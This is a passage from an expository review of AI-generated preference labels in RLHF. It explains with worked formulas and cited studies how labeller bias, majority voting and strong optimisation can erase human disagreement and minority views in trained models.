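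### Why a labeller's uncertainty is different from a split among people

A labeller's probability for an answer usually reflects uncertainty about which answer is better, not the share of people who would choose it. A model may give 0.6 to one of two long proofs because it can't determine which is correct, even though every mathematician would choose the same one. It may also give a probability near 1 to concerts because most people prefer them, even though many people don't.

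Ni and colleagues describe a case in which 60% of people choose one label and 40% choose the other. A model that predicts the majority's label with 100% confidence has no calibration error by the usual standard, which treats that label as correct. Used as a soft label, the same prediction would overstate the majority's share by 40 percentage points.

A labeller can be well calibrated and still fail to predict how people will divide. Suppose it gives the first answer a probability of 0.6 in each of ten pairs, and everyone prefers the first answer in six pairs and the second in the other four. The labeller is perfectly calibrated, since the answers it rated at 0.6 won 60% of the time, but people agreed with each other on every pair.

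A formula from Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, separates the two kinds of uncertainty. They measure how ambiguous a rule is by asking raters whether it permits or prohibits particular cases. Each rater *k* gets a value *x*ₖ of 1 for "permits", 0 for "prohibits" or 0.5 if their answers point both ways. If the average is *x̄*, the disagreement score is 4*x̄*(1 − *x̄*), which runs from 0 to 1 and equals the sum of two parts:

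4*x̄*(1 − *x̄*) = 4 × average of *x*ₖ(1 − *x*ₖ) + 4 × variance of *x*ₖ between raters.

The first part measures how undecided individual raters are, and the second measures how much they differ from one another. If ten raters are all undecided, every value is 0.5 and the score of 1 comes entirely from indecision. If five say "permits" and five say "prohibits", the score is also 1, but all of it comes from differences between raters.

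A single AI labeller is one rater, so the second part is zero whatever probability it gives. To learn about a split, a developer has to ask a different question, such as what share of people would prefer each answer, or find a way to get several raters. Developers can try to do this by sampling one model repeatedly, giving it personas or assembling a panel of different models.

### Repeated sampling

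The simplest way to get a spread of answers from a model is to run the same prompt many times. Ni and colleagues sampled ten answers and used the proportion of each as the forecast, then compared this with asking the model directly what share of people would choose each answer. The directly stated share was closer to the human share in 92.5% of comparisons on random items and 98.3% on items that divided people. Sampling was better, though, at predicting the majority's label.

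The wording of the prompt explains part of this result. In the sampling condition, the researchers asked for the most likely human label. If people split 60/40 in favor of "concerts", a model that knew the split exactly should answer "concerts" ten times out of ten, which looks like a forecast of 100%.

Asking for the model's own choice avoids that problem, but if the model chooses concerts with a probability of 0.95, more samples only give a more precise estimate of that probability. A developer can raise the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. When there are two options, a temperature of *T* raises the odds to the power 1/*T*. At *T* = 2, a probability of 0.95 falls to 0.81, and a probability of 0.99 on a settled question falls to 0.91. Raising the temperature makes the answers to both questions more varied but adds no information about which question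 divides people.

In Inoshita and colleagues' experiment, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 brought the models' labels closer to the human distribution. The divergence fell from 0.575 to 0.554 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 0.547 to 0.454 for Qwen3-8B. But the researchers warn that sampling differs from human disagreement, because people disagree for reasons such as culture and experience, while temperature only changes the randomness of one model's output.

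Repeated samples may also be less varied than they look. Jiang and colleagues had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, on a scale where answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this baseline is easy to exceed, since any two answers to the same request will have a lot in common. They found that some of the effect remained, and that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. Their criticism weakens the claim that models are strikingly repetitive, but a developer still couldn't learn from more varied text how many people hold each view.

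### Personas

A persona prompt is an instruction to a model to answer as someone else, such as a student activist or a university administrator. Dong and colleagues used GPT-5 to write short descriptions of such people, in pairs with opposing outlooks. In their preliminary tests, models that were asked only to adopt an identity and give a yes-or-no judgment produced a narrow range of responses, especially models that didn't reason first.

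The researchers therefore had the model first expand each identity into a short paragraph about that person's values and concerns, which they included in the prompt asking for the judgment. For the music question, "a retired sound engineer" might become someone who has spent decades removing background noise and can't enjoy a crowded hall. The paragraph gives the model a basis for answering differently, which the job title alone may not.

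To test the full procedure, the researchers wrote 20 university policies on speech and applied them to 20 cases based on real campus disputes. Thirty Americans (ten Republicans, ten Democrats and ten independents) judged each policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the simulated raters' judgments. The ranking of policies by simulated disagreement had a correlation of 0.48 with the ranking by human disagreement. When the researchers asked a model directly how much people would disagree about a policy, its ratings matched the human ranking much less well.

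This suggests that working through concrete cases from several viewpoints helps a model recognise contested rules. But with only 20 policies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to above 0.7. The 0.48 correlation is also for the whole procedure, so it doesn't show how much the added paragraph contributed.

A ranking by amount of disagreement also does not test whether the simulated people answered as their real counterparts would. The choice of personas largely determines the share giving each answer. If a developer writes 15 personas who love crowds and 15 who hate them, a split near 50/50 on the music question reflects that choice, even if the population divides 60/40. To estimate the population's split, the developer would need to know how common each outlook is, and the model would have to play each one accurately.

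Writing more personas also has diminishing returns. Dong and colleagues note that newly generated raters tend to resemble earlier ones. In a test with 30 personas, their scores stabilized before they had used all of them. This shows that smaller groups from the same pool gave similar rankings, but not that the pool covered the range of real opinion.

### Panels of different models

A panel uses different models instead of invented people, in the hope that systems from different companies will make different judgments. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on four datasets. In three of the datasets, 100 people had judged each item. For two of these, they judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and for the third, they judged which of two events better explains a story. The fourth dataset, RewardBench,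 contains preference pairs, each with a fixed correct answer.

Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of the 100 people or with RewardBench's answer. He then measured how correlated the judges' errors were, meaning how much more often two judges were wrong on the same items than expected by chance.

Correlated errors reduce the information in a panel, much as interviewing nine members of one household gives a pollster less information than interviewing nine strangers. Suppose each of *n* votes has variance σ² and each pair of votes has correlation *r*. The variance of their average is

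σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*.

The average of *m* independent votes has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that would be as informative as the panel:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

This formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. Kohli applies it to *r*, the average correlation between the judges' errors. Nine judges count as nine votes if *r* is 0 and as one vote if *r* is 1. On RewardBench, *r* was 0.44, so the panel counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99 votes.

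| Dataset | Average error correlation | Effective votes from nine judges | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI (story explanations) | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench (preference pairs) | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Adding judges hardly helps, because the formula can never give more than 1/*r* votes. At a correlation of 0.44, 100 judges would count as only 2.24 votes. For comparison, Kohli simulated panels of ten people from the human labels and estimated that such panels would count as 4.0 to 5.8 votes.

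Choosing models from different companies made little difference on MNLI. The average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation of any pair, at 0.60. Having the judges reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

If people split 51 to 49, a judge that sides with the 49 counts as wrong, so an "error" on a contested item can mean agreeing with a large minority. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and 36 of these were among the third of items that divided people most. On average, about 35% of people agreed with the panel's answer on these 51 items. A developer who saw only the panel's votes could easily mistake this minority view for a consensus. The RewardBench result is less relevant here because that benchmark's correct answers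 leave little room for legitimate disagreement.

Kohli also compared the spread of the panel's votes with the spread among the 100 people on MNLI. The distance between them, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.19 on the third of items where people agreed most and 0.35 on the third where they were most divided. Some increase is unavoidable with only nine votes, because nine people drawn at random from a 60/40 population would miss its split by 0.13 on average, and by less if the population were closer to unanimous. But the panel was much further from the human spread than such a small sample would explain.

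The panel's votes gave some indication of which items were contested, since disagreement among the models had a correlation of 0.30 with disagreement among people. Nakamura and colleagues also found that models disagreed more on texts that divided human coders.

More independent judges would improve a panel's accuracy but wouldn't necessarily reproduce a human split. Nine judges who always chose the answer most people prefer, apart from rare and unrelated mistakes, would count as nine effective votes. Yet on the music question they would nearly always vote 9–0 or 8–1 for concerts. A split close to 60/40 would require about four judges in ten to prefer recordings, and building the models at different companies doesn't make that likely.

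## What the reward model and the trained model make of a split

Even if a label correctly records how humans split, the trained model may not reflect that split. The reward model turns the label into a gap between two scores, and reinforcement learning turns that gap into how often the policy gives each answer. Standard formulas describe both steps, so we can trace a 60/40 split over live music from the label to the policy.

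### From labels to scores

The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Liu and colleagues point out that only the gap is meaningful, because adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the probability.

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. If a share *p* of the labels favours concerts, the best fit is a probability of exactly *p*, which requires

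gap = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

If the labels match a 60/40 split, the gap between the two scores is log 1.5, or 0.405. If an AI labeller picks concerts 95 times in 100, the gap is log 19, or 2.94. A soft label of 0.6 has the same effect as 100 hard labels of which 60 favour concerts. If every label favours concerts, no gap is large enough for a perfect fit, so the scores keep moving apart until training stops.

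*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the formula's assumption that each answer has one hidden reward and that raters' choices vary randomly around it. The reward gap is therefore 0.405 whether raters form two camps with firm opposing preferences or every rater wavers, and the policy learns only from that gap.

### From scores to answers

Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average score after subtracting the drift penalty. The penalty is a number β multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A smaller β allows more movement. The best possible policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. For two answers, this means that

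odds for A after training = starting odds for A × e^(gap/β).

If the reward model has learned the gap from the previous step, the multiplier is (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/β). *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the same result for RLHF and DPO. The table shows how often the policy would argue for concerts if it started with even odds.

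| Labels favouring concerts | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% | practically 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | practically 100% |
| 95% | 95% | 99.7% | practically 100% | practically 100% |

At β = 1, the policy reproduces the split in its training labels. It gives the majority's preferred answer 60% of the time when trained on the human labels and 95% of the time when trained on the AI labeller's. The AI labels exaggerate the majority, and training does not exaggerate it further.

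At β = 0.1, the policy argues for concerts 98.3% of the time, even though the human labels represented everyone perfectly. Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. In that range, replacing human labels with one-sided AI labels makes little practical difference on this question. At β = 0.1, someone who asked 50 times would get the case for recordings about once from the policy trained on human labels and practically never from the one trained on AI labels.

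The drift penalty limits this effect, although Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty for causing it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) shows that without any penalty, the policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead. It is therefore more accurate to say that the usual penalty is too weak to preserve a split.

Developers have a good reason to keep β low. Suppose 90% of raters notice which answer adds up a restaurant bill correctly. At β = 1, the policy would give the wrong total 10% of the time, while at β = 0.1 it would almost never do so. Exaggerating the majority's preference is useful here because the other 10% made a mistake. Slocum and colleagues make this point about a well-known Anthropic preference dataset in which raters disagree 37% of the time, much of it thought to be random noise. But the same β usually applies to both the restaurant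 bill and the music question, and developers can't tell from the gap between two scores whether the dissenters were careless or had different tastes.

The formula describes an ideal policy that real training may not reach. Its numbers also depend on the scale of the scores, since multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that a lopsided starting model can also nearly eliminate an opinion, even when the reward model's probabilities are moderate. Suppose the starting model argues for recordings 99% of the time, and the labels exactly match a 60/40 human split in favor of concerts. The trained policy then argues for concerts 1.5% of the time at β = 1 and 37% at β = 0.1, neither of which is close to the human split. So β = 1 preserves a split only when the starting model is evenly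 balanced.

A real policy can also produce many different answers in favor of concerts. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) extends the result to this case. If every answer for concerts scores at least some amount Δ more than every answer for recordings, the combined odds for concerts rise by a factor of at least e^(Δ/β), no matter how many ways there are to phrase the minority's preference for recordings.

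### Majority votes and single raters

Human labels may not record the split either. Zhang and colleagues note that when several people rate the same pair, developers normally train on the majority's choice. A three-to-two vote then produces the same label as a five-to-zero vote.

On questions with a 60/40 split, a randomly chosen person picks the majority's side 60% of the time. The majority of three people picks it 64.8% of the time, and the majority of five 68.3%. With 101 people, the figure is about 98%, more one-sided than the AI labeller that picks concerts 95% of the time. Taking the majority of even a small panel therefore exaggerates the split, and with a large panel the minority's view almost disappears from the labels. This is awkward for developers, because a larger panel otherwise gives a better picture of what people think.

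One rater per pair can preserve the split better than a panel that votes. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 pairs on similar matters of taste, all with a 60/40 split, and a different random person labels each one. About 600 labels will favour the majority view and 400 the minority view, so a reward model that treats the pairs alike should learn a gap close to 0.405. Keeping all of a panel's labels as separate training examples has the same advantage.

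An AI labeller also gives one label per pair, but it is the same rater every time. If it reliably prefers the majority's side, all 1,000 labels will agree, and collecting more of them won't reveal the 40% who disagree.

Single human labels preserve the split only under certain conditions. The reward model has to generalise across similar pairs, since each label records only which answer one rater preferred. The raters also need to resemble the people the model will serve. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* recommends choosing raters who reflect the diversity of that population, but notes that most developers disclose little about whom they recruit. Finally, the two answers must differ in ways that people disagree about, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that answers in standard preference datasets often don't.

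Pairwise labels also leave out how strongly people prefer one response to the other. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* observes that scoring each response separately preserves more of this detail, even compared with pairwise data that keep every rater's choice. Suppose 60 people mildly prefer the case for concerts, scoring it 4 and the case for recordings 3, while 40 people strongly prefer the case for recordings, scoring it 5 and the case for concerts 1. Concerts win the vote, but recordings have the higher average score, 3.8 against 2.8. Training on average scores will therefore push the policy in the opposite direction from training on votes.

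Some contested pairs never reach the reward model. Zhang and colleagues mention that the original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, so they had to restore these pairs to study them.

### When the AI labeller sides with the minority

The AI labeller has so far exaggerated the majority view, but the outcome is much worse if it favours the minority view. Suppose it picks recordings 95% of the time, although 60% of people prefer concerts. The gap is now −2.94, and from even odds the policy argues for concerts 5% of the time at β = 1 and practically never at β = 0.1. With strong optimisation, the policy therefore nearly always gives the answer that 60% of people like less, compared with 40% when it was trained on human labels.

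When optimisation is strong, a much weaker tilt in the labels is enough to change which side the policy usually argues for. If the labeller picks concerts 45% of the time, its labels are 15 percentage points from the human split of 60%, but at β = 0.1 the policy argues for concerts 12% of the time, compared with 98.3% under human labels. The labeller that picked concerts 95% of the time was 35 points from the human split, but its labels raised the policy's share only from 98.3% to nearly 100%.

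The size of the bias, as *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* defines it, can therefore be a poor predictor of its effect on the policy. When β is small, that effect depends mostly on whether the AI labels fall on the same side of 50% as the human labels.

Adding some human labels may not fix the problem. If the AI labeller picks concerts 5% of the time and people pick them 60% of the time, human labels must make up more than 82% of the total before most labels favour concerts. With an equal mix, 32.5% of labels would favour concerts, and at β = 0.1 the policy would almost always argue for recordings.

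These figures are calculated, not measured. Kohli's nine judges sometimes all missed the majority's answer, but they were judging sentence pairs rather than preference pairs. How often AI labellers side with the minority on contested preference pairs is an open question, possibly the most important one for a developer who optimises strongly.

### Whether reward models register contested pairs

The calculations assume that the reward model learns the right gap for each pair. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models give smaller gaps to pairs on which people disagree. They trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, first using one combined label per pair and then using every rater's label as a separate example. They trained both Bradley-Terry models and regression models, which predict each answer's 1–5 score. They also tested two larger public reward models,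 Skywork (27B) and Nemotron (70B), on MultiPref.

The researchers used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to measure how well the gaps identified contested pairs. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen uncontested pair, counting ties as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. For this test, a pair counted as contested if raters significantly preferred opposite answers.

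| Reward model | AUROC on MultiPref | AUROC on HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every rater's label | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Regression, combined labels | not tested | 0.488 |
| Regression, every rater's label | not tested | 0.481 |
| Skywork | 0.494 | not tested |
| Nemotron | 0.400 | not tested |

Every score was below chance, some only slightly. With Nemotron, the contested pair had the larger gap about 60% of the time. This may happen for the same reason as with LLM judges, which is that the answers that divide people are often easy to tell apart.

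The reward models had still learned something about what people like. In 64–68% of comparisons, they gave the higher score to the answer the rater preferred. No model could reach 100% because the raters contradicted each other.

Using every rater's label made the Bradley-Terry model less confident. On MultiPref pairs that people agreed about, the average probability it gave to its preferred answer fell from 0.79 to 0.67. The formula predicts smaller reward gaps when the dissenting labels stay in the data. But the low AUROC shows that the gaps weren't reliably smaller on pairs that divided people, so keeping the dissenting labels wasn't enough to identify those pairs.

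Even an ideal Bradley-Terry model wouldn't score 1 on this test. It would give a gap near zero both to a pair that divides people evenly and to a pair whose answers everyone finds equally good. It would also give a fairly large gap to a contested pair if most people preferred one answer. These limits don't fully explain scores below 0.5, though, because reward models that predict a spread of scores did better than chance on the same data. The texts therefore contain some information about disagreement that the standard models didn't use.

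People provided all the labels in this experiment, so a developer who avoids AI labels can still end up with a reward model that pushes the policy as hard on contested pairs as on clear ones.

### Training on simulated disagreement

Dierking and colleagues followed simulated disagreement through both steps. They used CDEval, a set of questions that each offer two reasonable options for an everyday decision, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it open. The two options reflect opposite ends of one of six cultural-value dimensions, which for the trip question is how comfortable someone is with uncertainty. For each dimension, the researchers chose a side and gave each question one label. The labels favoured that side on all the questions, on a random 75% or on a random 55%, much as if a different person had answered each question.

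The reward models trained on 75/25 labels gave the majority's option the higher score on 83–100% of new questions. This figure alone doesn't establish Dierking and colleagues' conclusion that the signal passed to the policy was close to a hard label, because a model that represented a 75/25 split perfectly would also score the majority's option higher every time. The size of the gap between the two options' scores would show how close the signal was to a hard label.

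| Labels favouring one side | Gap the formula predicts | Typical gaps in the trained reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | no limit | 0.08–0.50 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.03–0.26 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.01 or less |

The gaps usually shrank as disagreement grew, so the reward models retained some information about the split. But the gaps were far smaller than predicted, probably because each model trained on only about 220 to 250 pairs, in six or seven steps. A gap of 0.10 at β = 0.1 would turn even odds into a 73% chance. Its closeness to the original 75/25 split is a coincidence, which is a good reason not to apply the formula's percentages directly to a real model.

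The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 policies on these scores, covering both sides of each dimension. They asked the policies new questions without requesting either perspective, and counted how often each policy gave the higher probability to the side it was trained towards. Because they trained towards both sides, this rate averaged 50% before training.

With the strongest optimisation (β = 0.001), the policy leaned towards the trained side on 92% of questions after unanimous labels, 93% after 75/25 labels and 70% after 55/45 labels. With the weakest (β = 0.2), the figures were 52%, 58% and 47%. Under strong optimisation, then, the policy leaned towards the trained side about as often when a quarter of the labels favoured the other side as when none did.

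These percentages don't show how often the policy would give each answer. A policy that gave the trained side a 75% probability on every question would score 100%, even though it matched the split exactly. Dierking and colleagues ran each setting only once, and about a third of the written answers from the most strongly optimised policies trained on unanimous labels were malformed. The experiment supports the prediction that disagreement in the labels can disappear under strong optimisation, but it doesn't test the exact amounts.

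One-sided labels can also make a model less likely to adopt the other view when a user asks for it. In a separate test, the researchers used DPO to train GPT-4.1 mini on pairs that always favoured one side, as a decisive AI labeller with a consistent stance would. They counted a question as steerable if the model chose whichever side the prompt told it to adopt. At β = 2, over 80% of questions remained steerable, but at β = 0.05, a value in the range developers commonly use, fewer than 25% did.

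Training reduced steerability less when models wrote their own answers than when they answered multiple-choice questions. After Llama 3.1 models had been trained to imitate one side's answers in three passes through the data, they could still be steered on fewer than 1% of multiple-choice questions. When asked to argue for the opposite side in their own words, the same models could often still do it. Their answers averaged 5.12, down from 6.28 before training, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the request.

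Each of these models was trained on a few hundred questions about a single value, all pushing the model in the same direction. Commercial training covers a much wider range of prompts and objectives, so a few one-sided labels on live music could have a much weaker effect.

### What happens to models trained on AI labels

Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024), in *Under the Surface*, trained models directly on AI labels, but these models were not policies. For their main evidence about minority opinions, they had five language models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, classify texts by sentiment, offensiveness, hate speech and how widely people share a moral belief. They varied the randomness settings to imitate a group of human raters. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human majority's label most often and minority labels least often. On one text about age, four people gave sentiment labels of 1, 2, 4 and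 4, while all five of the model's labels were 1.

The researchers then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on AI labels. They report that it favoured the majority's labels even more than its training data did and sometimes left out minority opinions entirely. This suggests that a model trained on one-sided AI labels can become more one-sided than the labels themselves. However, a classifier can also amplify the most common label when people supply the data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of AI labelling.

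Das and colleagues also trained RoBERTa as a reward model on either human or AI preferences. In one dataset, P2C, raters chose which of two sentences sounded more positive or negative, and in the other, CoBBLEr, they chose the better of two answers to a question.

| Reward model trained on | P2C, human labels | P2C, AI labels | CoBBLEr, human labels | CoBBLEr, AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | 49% | 33% | 80% | 67% |
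| AI preferences | 34% | 66% | 69% | 75% |

In the test sets, reward models trained on AI preferences correctly predicted human preferences less often than those trained on human preferences, by 15 percentage points in P2C and 11 in CoBBLEr. The models trained on AI labels therefore learned noticeably different preferences.

The paper also suggests that AI preferences may be easier to learn. They were for P2C, where GPT-3 tended to choose the sentence with the strongest emotional words, a simple pattern for a small model to copy. But in CoBBLEr, the model trained and tested on human labels was more accurate. CoBBLEr contains only 50 questions, so neither result is much evidence about preference labels in general, and AI labellers have improved a lot since then.

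A reward model trained on AI labels could predict human labels less accurately overall without being any more biased towards the majority, so lower accuracy doesn't by itself show that a range of views has been lost. Das and colleagues didn't check whether the errors fell mainly on minority preferences, and they didn't use these reward models to train a policy.

There is very little direct evidence on how AI labels affect the range of views a model expresses. Lee and colleagues trained policies on human and AI labels for the same pairs, but they measured which answers people preferred on average. Dierking and colleagues measured the views that policies favoured, but their labels came from a simulation. A brief search found no later experiment that trains policies on both kinds of label and compares the views those policies express, though one may exist.

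Such an experiment would need contested questions with labels from many people. Researchers could train the same starting model on single human labels, majority votes and AI labels, then sample each policy many times on new questions and compare its answers with the human split. They would also need to vary β, because the formulas predict that the three policies will differ most under weak optimisation. Under strong optimisation, all three should give nearly the same one-sided answers, except on questions where the AI labeller chooses the minority's answer.

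## Whose values the AI labels carry

When a policy is strongly optimised on preference labels, its answer to a contested question depends mostly on which side those labels favour. If people are divided and an AI labeller still prefers one answer, its choice can't be based on human agreement, but could come from a habit it learned in training, the wording of its instructions, or the way the two answers were written.

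### What tips the verdict

Radharapu and colleagues noticed several habits in their LLM judges' verdicts on no-consensus questions:

- In moral dilemmas, the judges often used utilitarian reasoning, which weighs an action by its total consequences, and favoured saving more lives.
- On scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary tract infections, they defaulted to "no".
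- On American political disputes, such as whether to take "In God We Trust" off the currency, they relied on constitutional precedent.
- On matters of taste, they found practical reasons to choose, for example that watching sport on television is more convenient.

Each of these is a respectable way to decide, but each favours some people's views over others'. A utilitarian judge would tend to favour paralysing one patient to save four from paralysis, while many people think nobody may do that to a patient, however many others it would save. Precedent is a poor guide to whether the motto should stay on the currency, because the people who want it removed are asking for a change. A judge that answers "no" makes a stronger claim than one that answers "the evidence is mixed".

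The paper gives these as examples and doesn't count how often they occur, so it is unclear how consistent the habits are. It also compares the habits to distributional pluralism, but the comparison is poor because a judge that always favours saving more lives doesn't reproduce the share of people who would do the same.

One full transcript shows how a model can favour a side in its verdicts without stating an opinion about it. When asked directly "Should people become vegetarian?", GPT-4o listed three arguments for and three against and called it a personal decision. As a pairwise judge, it chose the case for vegetarianism all three times. In its explanations, it praised that text for citing the American Dietetic Association and the United Nations and mostly faulted the other for having less detail and support, without ever saying that people should give up meat.

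A labeller that rewards statistics and official sources will still favour the positions backed by them. Citing a figure for livestock's greenhouse gas emissions is much easier than citing one for what a family recipe means to the people who cook it.

Several things could have produced this verdict. GPT-4o had written both texts and had cited named sources in only one. The case for vegetarianism came first in all three comparisons, so position bias may have helped. But when GPT-4o rated the texts separately, that case still scored higher in two of three rounds (8 against 7) and tied at 8 in the third. The judging prompt asked for accuracy, depth and detail, which were the priorities of the researchers who wrote it. The label therefore mixes the prompt writers' standards with whatever GPT-4o learned in training, and attributing it to either alone would be misleading.

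### Values as directions inside a model

*Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) proposes a theory of where a labeller's values come from. It starts with the puzzle of how a model can improve by training on its own judgments, as it did in one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, even though no new information seems to enter the process.

Young's answer is the latent value hypothesis. It proposes that a model learns a great deal about human values while learning to predict internet text, but uses little of that knowledge when it writes. Under this hypothesis, a constitution gets the model to use the knowledge when it compares two answers, and training on the resulting labels gets the model to use it in its writing too.

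The mathematical version treats the model's internal representation of an answer as a list of numbers, *h*. A direction is another list of the same length. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results (the dot product) measures how far the answer points in that direction. Young uses three directions:

- *v*\* is the true value direction. The further an answer points this way, the better it is, apart from some random noise.
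- *w* is the direction the model favours when it writes.
- *v*꜀ is the direction that the constitution selects when the model judges.

The labeller scores each answer by its dot product with *v*꜀, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference in scores into a preference. Training on these preferences changes the model's writing direction from *w* to *w* + λ*v*꜀. Here λ is 1/β, so a weaker drift penalty produces a larger shift. For small λ, Young proves that

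improvement ≈ λ × (Σ*v*꜀ · *v*\*),

where Σ describes how much the model's answers vary in each direction. If they vary equally in all directions, training helps whenever *v*꜀ · *v*\* is positive, which means that the angle between the selected direction and the true one is less than 90°.

Young's worked example uses two dimensions, with the true direction *v*\* = (1, 0), the model's writing direction *w* = (0.1, 0.995) and the constitution's direction *v*꜀ = (0.95, 0.31). Before training, the dot product of *w* and *v*\* is only 0.1, so the model's writing hardly distinguishes good answers from bad ones. With λ = 1, training changes the writing direction to *w* + *v*꜀ = (1.05, 1.305), which has a dot product of 0.63 with *v*\* after rescaling to length 1. If a bad constitution selected (−0.8, 0.6) instead, the dot product would be −0.40 and the model would favour worse answers.

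This theory has no experiments of its own, and it has gaps that matter for contested questions. The theorem covers only small changes, but developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which makes λ 10 to 100. The approximation may fail at those values unless the scores are tiny. The best evidence Young cites is earlier research on 13 chat models, which found that a single direction controls whether a model refuses a request, and that this direction exists even before safety training. But people largely agree about refusing the most harmful requests, so a direction for refusal is weak evidence that models also have one for the better answer to a moral dilemma.

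The hypothesis also implies that AI labels will fail where the training text contains little about the relevant values. Young's examples are new ethical dilemmas, the norms of particular cultures and values that changed after training, and he recommends human feedback for these. Young also acknowledges that the theory breaks down for qualities that are best in moderation, such as formality and level of detail, because no single direction always means "better". The theory therefore leaves out a lot of ordinary disagreement, since length was the most common source of disagreement in the preference data that Zhang and colleagues examined.

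On contested questions, a model's judgments may not be a better guide to values than its writing. Young argues that a model draws on more of its knowledge of values when it judges than when it writes. But in Radharapu and colleagues' study, models treated many questions as debatable when answering them and still picked a winner when judging.

### Two groups and one constitution

The main theorem assumes a single true direction, so it can't describe people who want different things. Young calls this assumption "a strong simplification," notes that communities have different norms, and repeats the analysis with several value directions in an appendix. There, each value improves or worsens according to its own dot product with the selected direction. Young applies this to pairs of goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but the same formula works for two groups of people.

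The paper has no numerical example with two groups, but it is simple to construct one. Keep the selected direction (0.95, 0.31) and assume again that answers vary equally in all directions. Let the first group's values point along *v*₁ = (1, 0) and the second group's along *v*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87). The dot products are:

- First group: 0.95 × 1 + 0.31 × 0 = 0.95
- Second group: 0.95 × (−0.5) + 0.31 × 0.87 = −0.21

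Training makes the answers better for the first group and worse for the second. If the groups make up 60% and 40% of the population, the average gain is 0.49. A developer who looked only at average ratings would see a clear success and miss that 40% of people were worse off.

A different constitution could help both groups. Their directions are 120° apart, and Young shows that the range of directions that help both is 180° minus that angle, or 60° here. The selected direction is about 12° outside this range. A constitution that selected the direction halfway between the two groups' directions, (0.5, 0.87), would give each group a gain of about 0.5.

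Choosing a direction within the range means choosing whom to favour. Young proves that the constitution with the largest total benefit points along the weighted sum of the value directions. With weights of 60% and 40%, this constitution would give the first group a gain of about 0.75 and the second about 0.2. If the first group were more than two-thirds of the population, it would leave the second group worse off. So a developer could know everybody's values exactly, count everybody equally and still harm a minority. Young concludes that designing a constitution is a normative choice as well as a technical one.

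Sometimes no constitution can help every group. This happens when two groups' values point in exactly opposite directions, or when a third group with values along (−0.5, −0.87) joins the two in the example. The three directions add up to zero, so the groups' gains do too, and any constitution that helps one group must hurt another.

### What a label is supposed to do

How much the second group's loss matters depends on what the labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that human raters can play.

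Under the extension model, raters apply the designers' preferences to far more cases than the designers could judge themselves. OpenAI's researchers described the labels for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, in this way. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject would-be raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

Under the evidence model, raters supply information about something that doesn't depend on the designers. It can be a fact, such as the correct dose of a medicine, or a community's opinion, such as whether people would find a remark offensive.

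Under the authority model, raters decide on behalf of a public, and Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". Their verdict gives the developer a reason to act because of who the raters are, even when there is no correct answer.

A 60/40 vote means something different in each role.

| Role of the label | Who should give it | What a 60/40 vote means | Whether an AI labeller can fill the role |
|---|---|---|---|
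| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Some raters misjudged what the designers want | Yes, if it follows their instructions well |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Some raters are wrong | Yes, if it is accurate |
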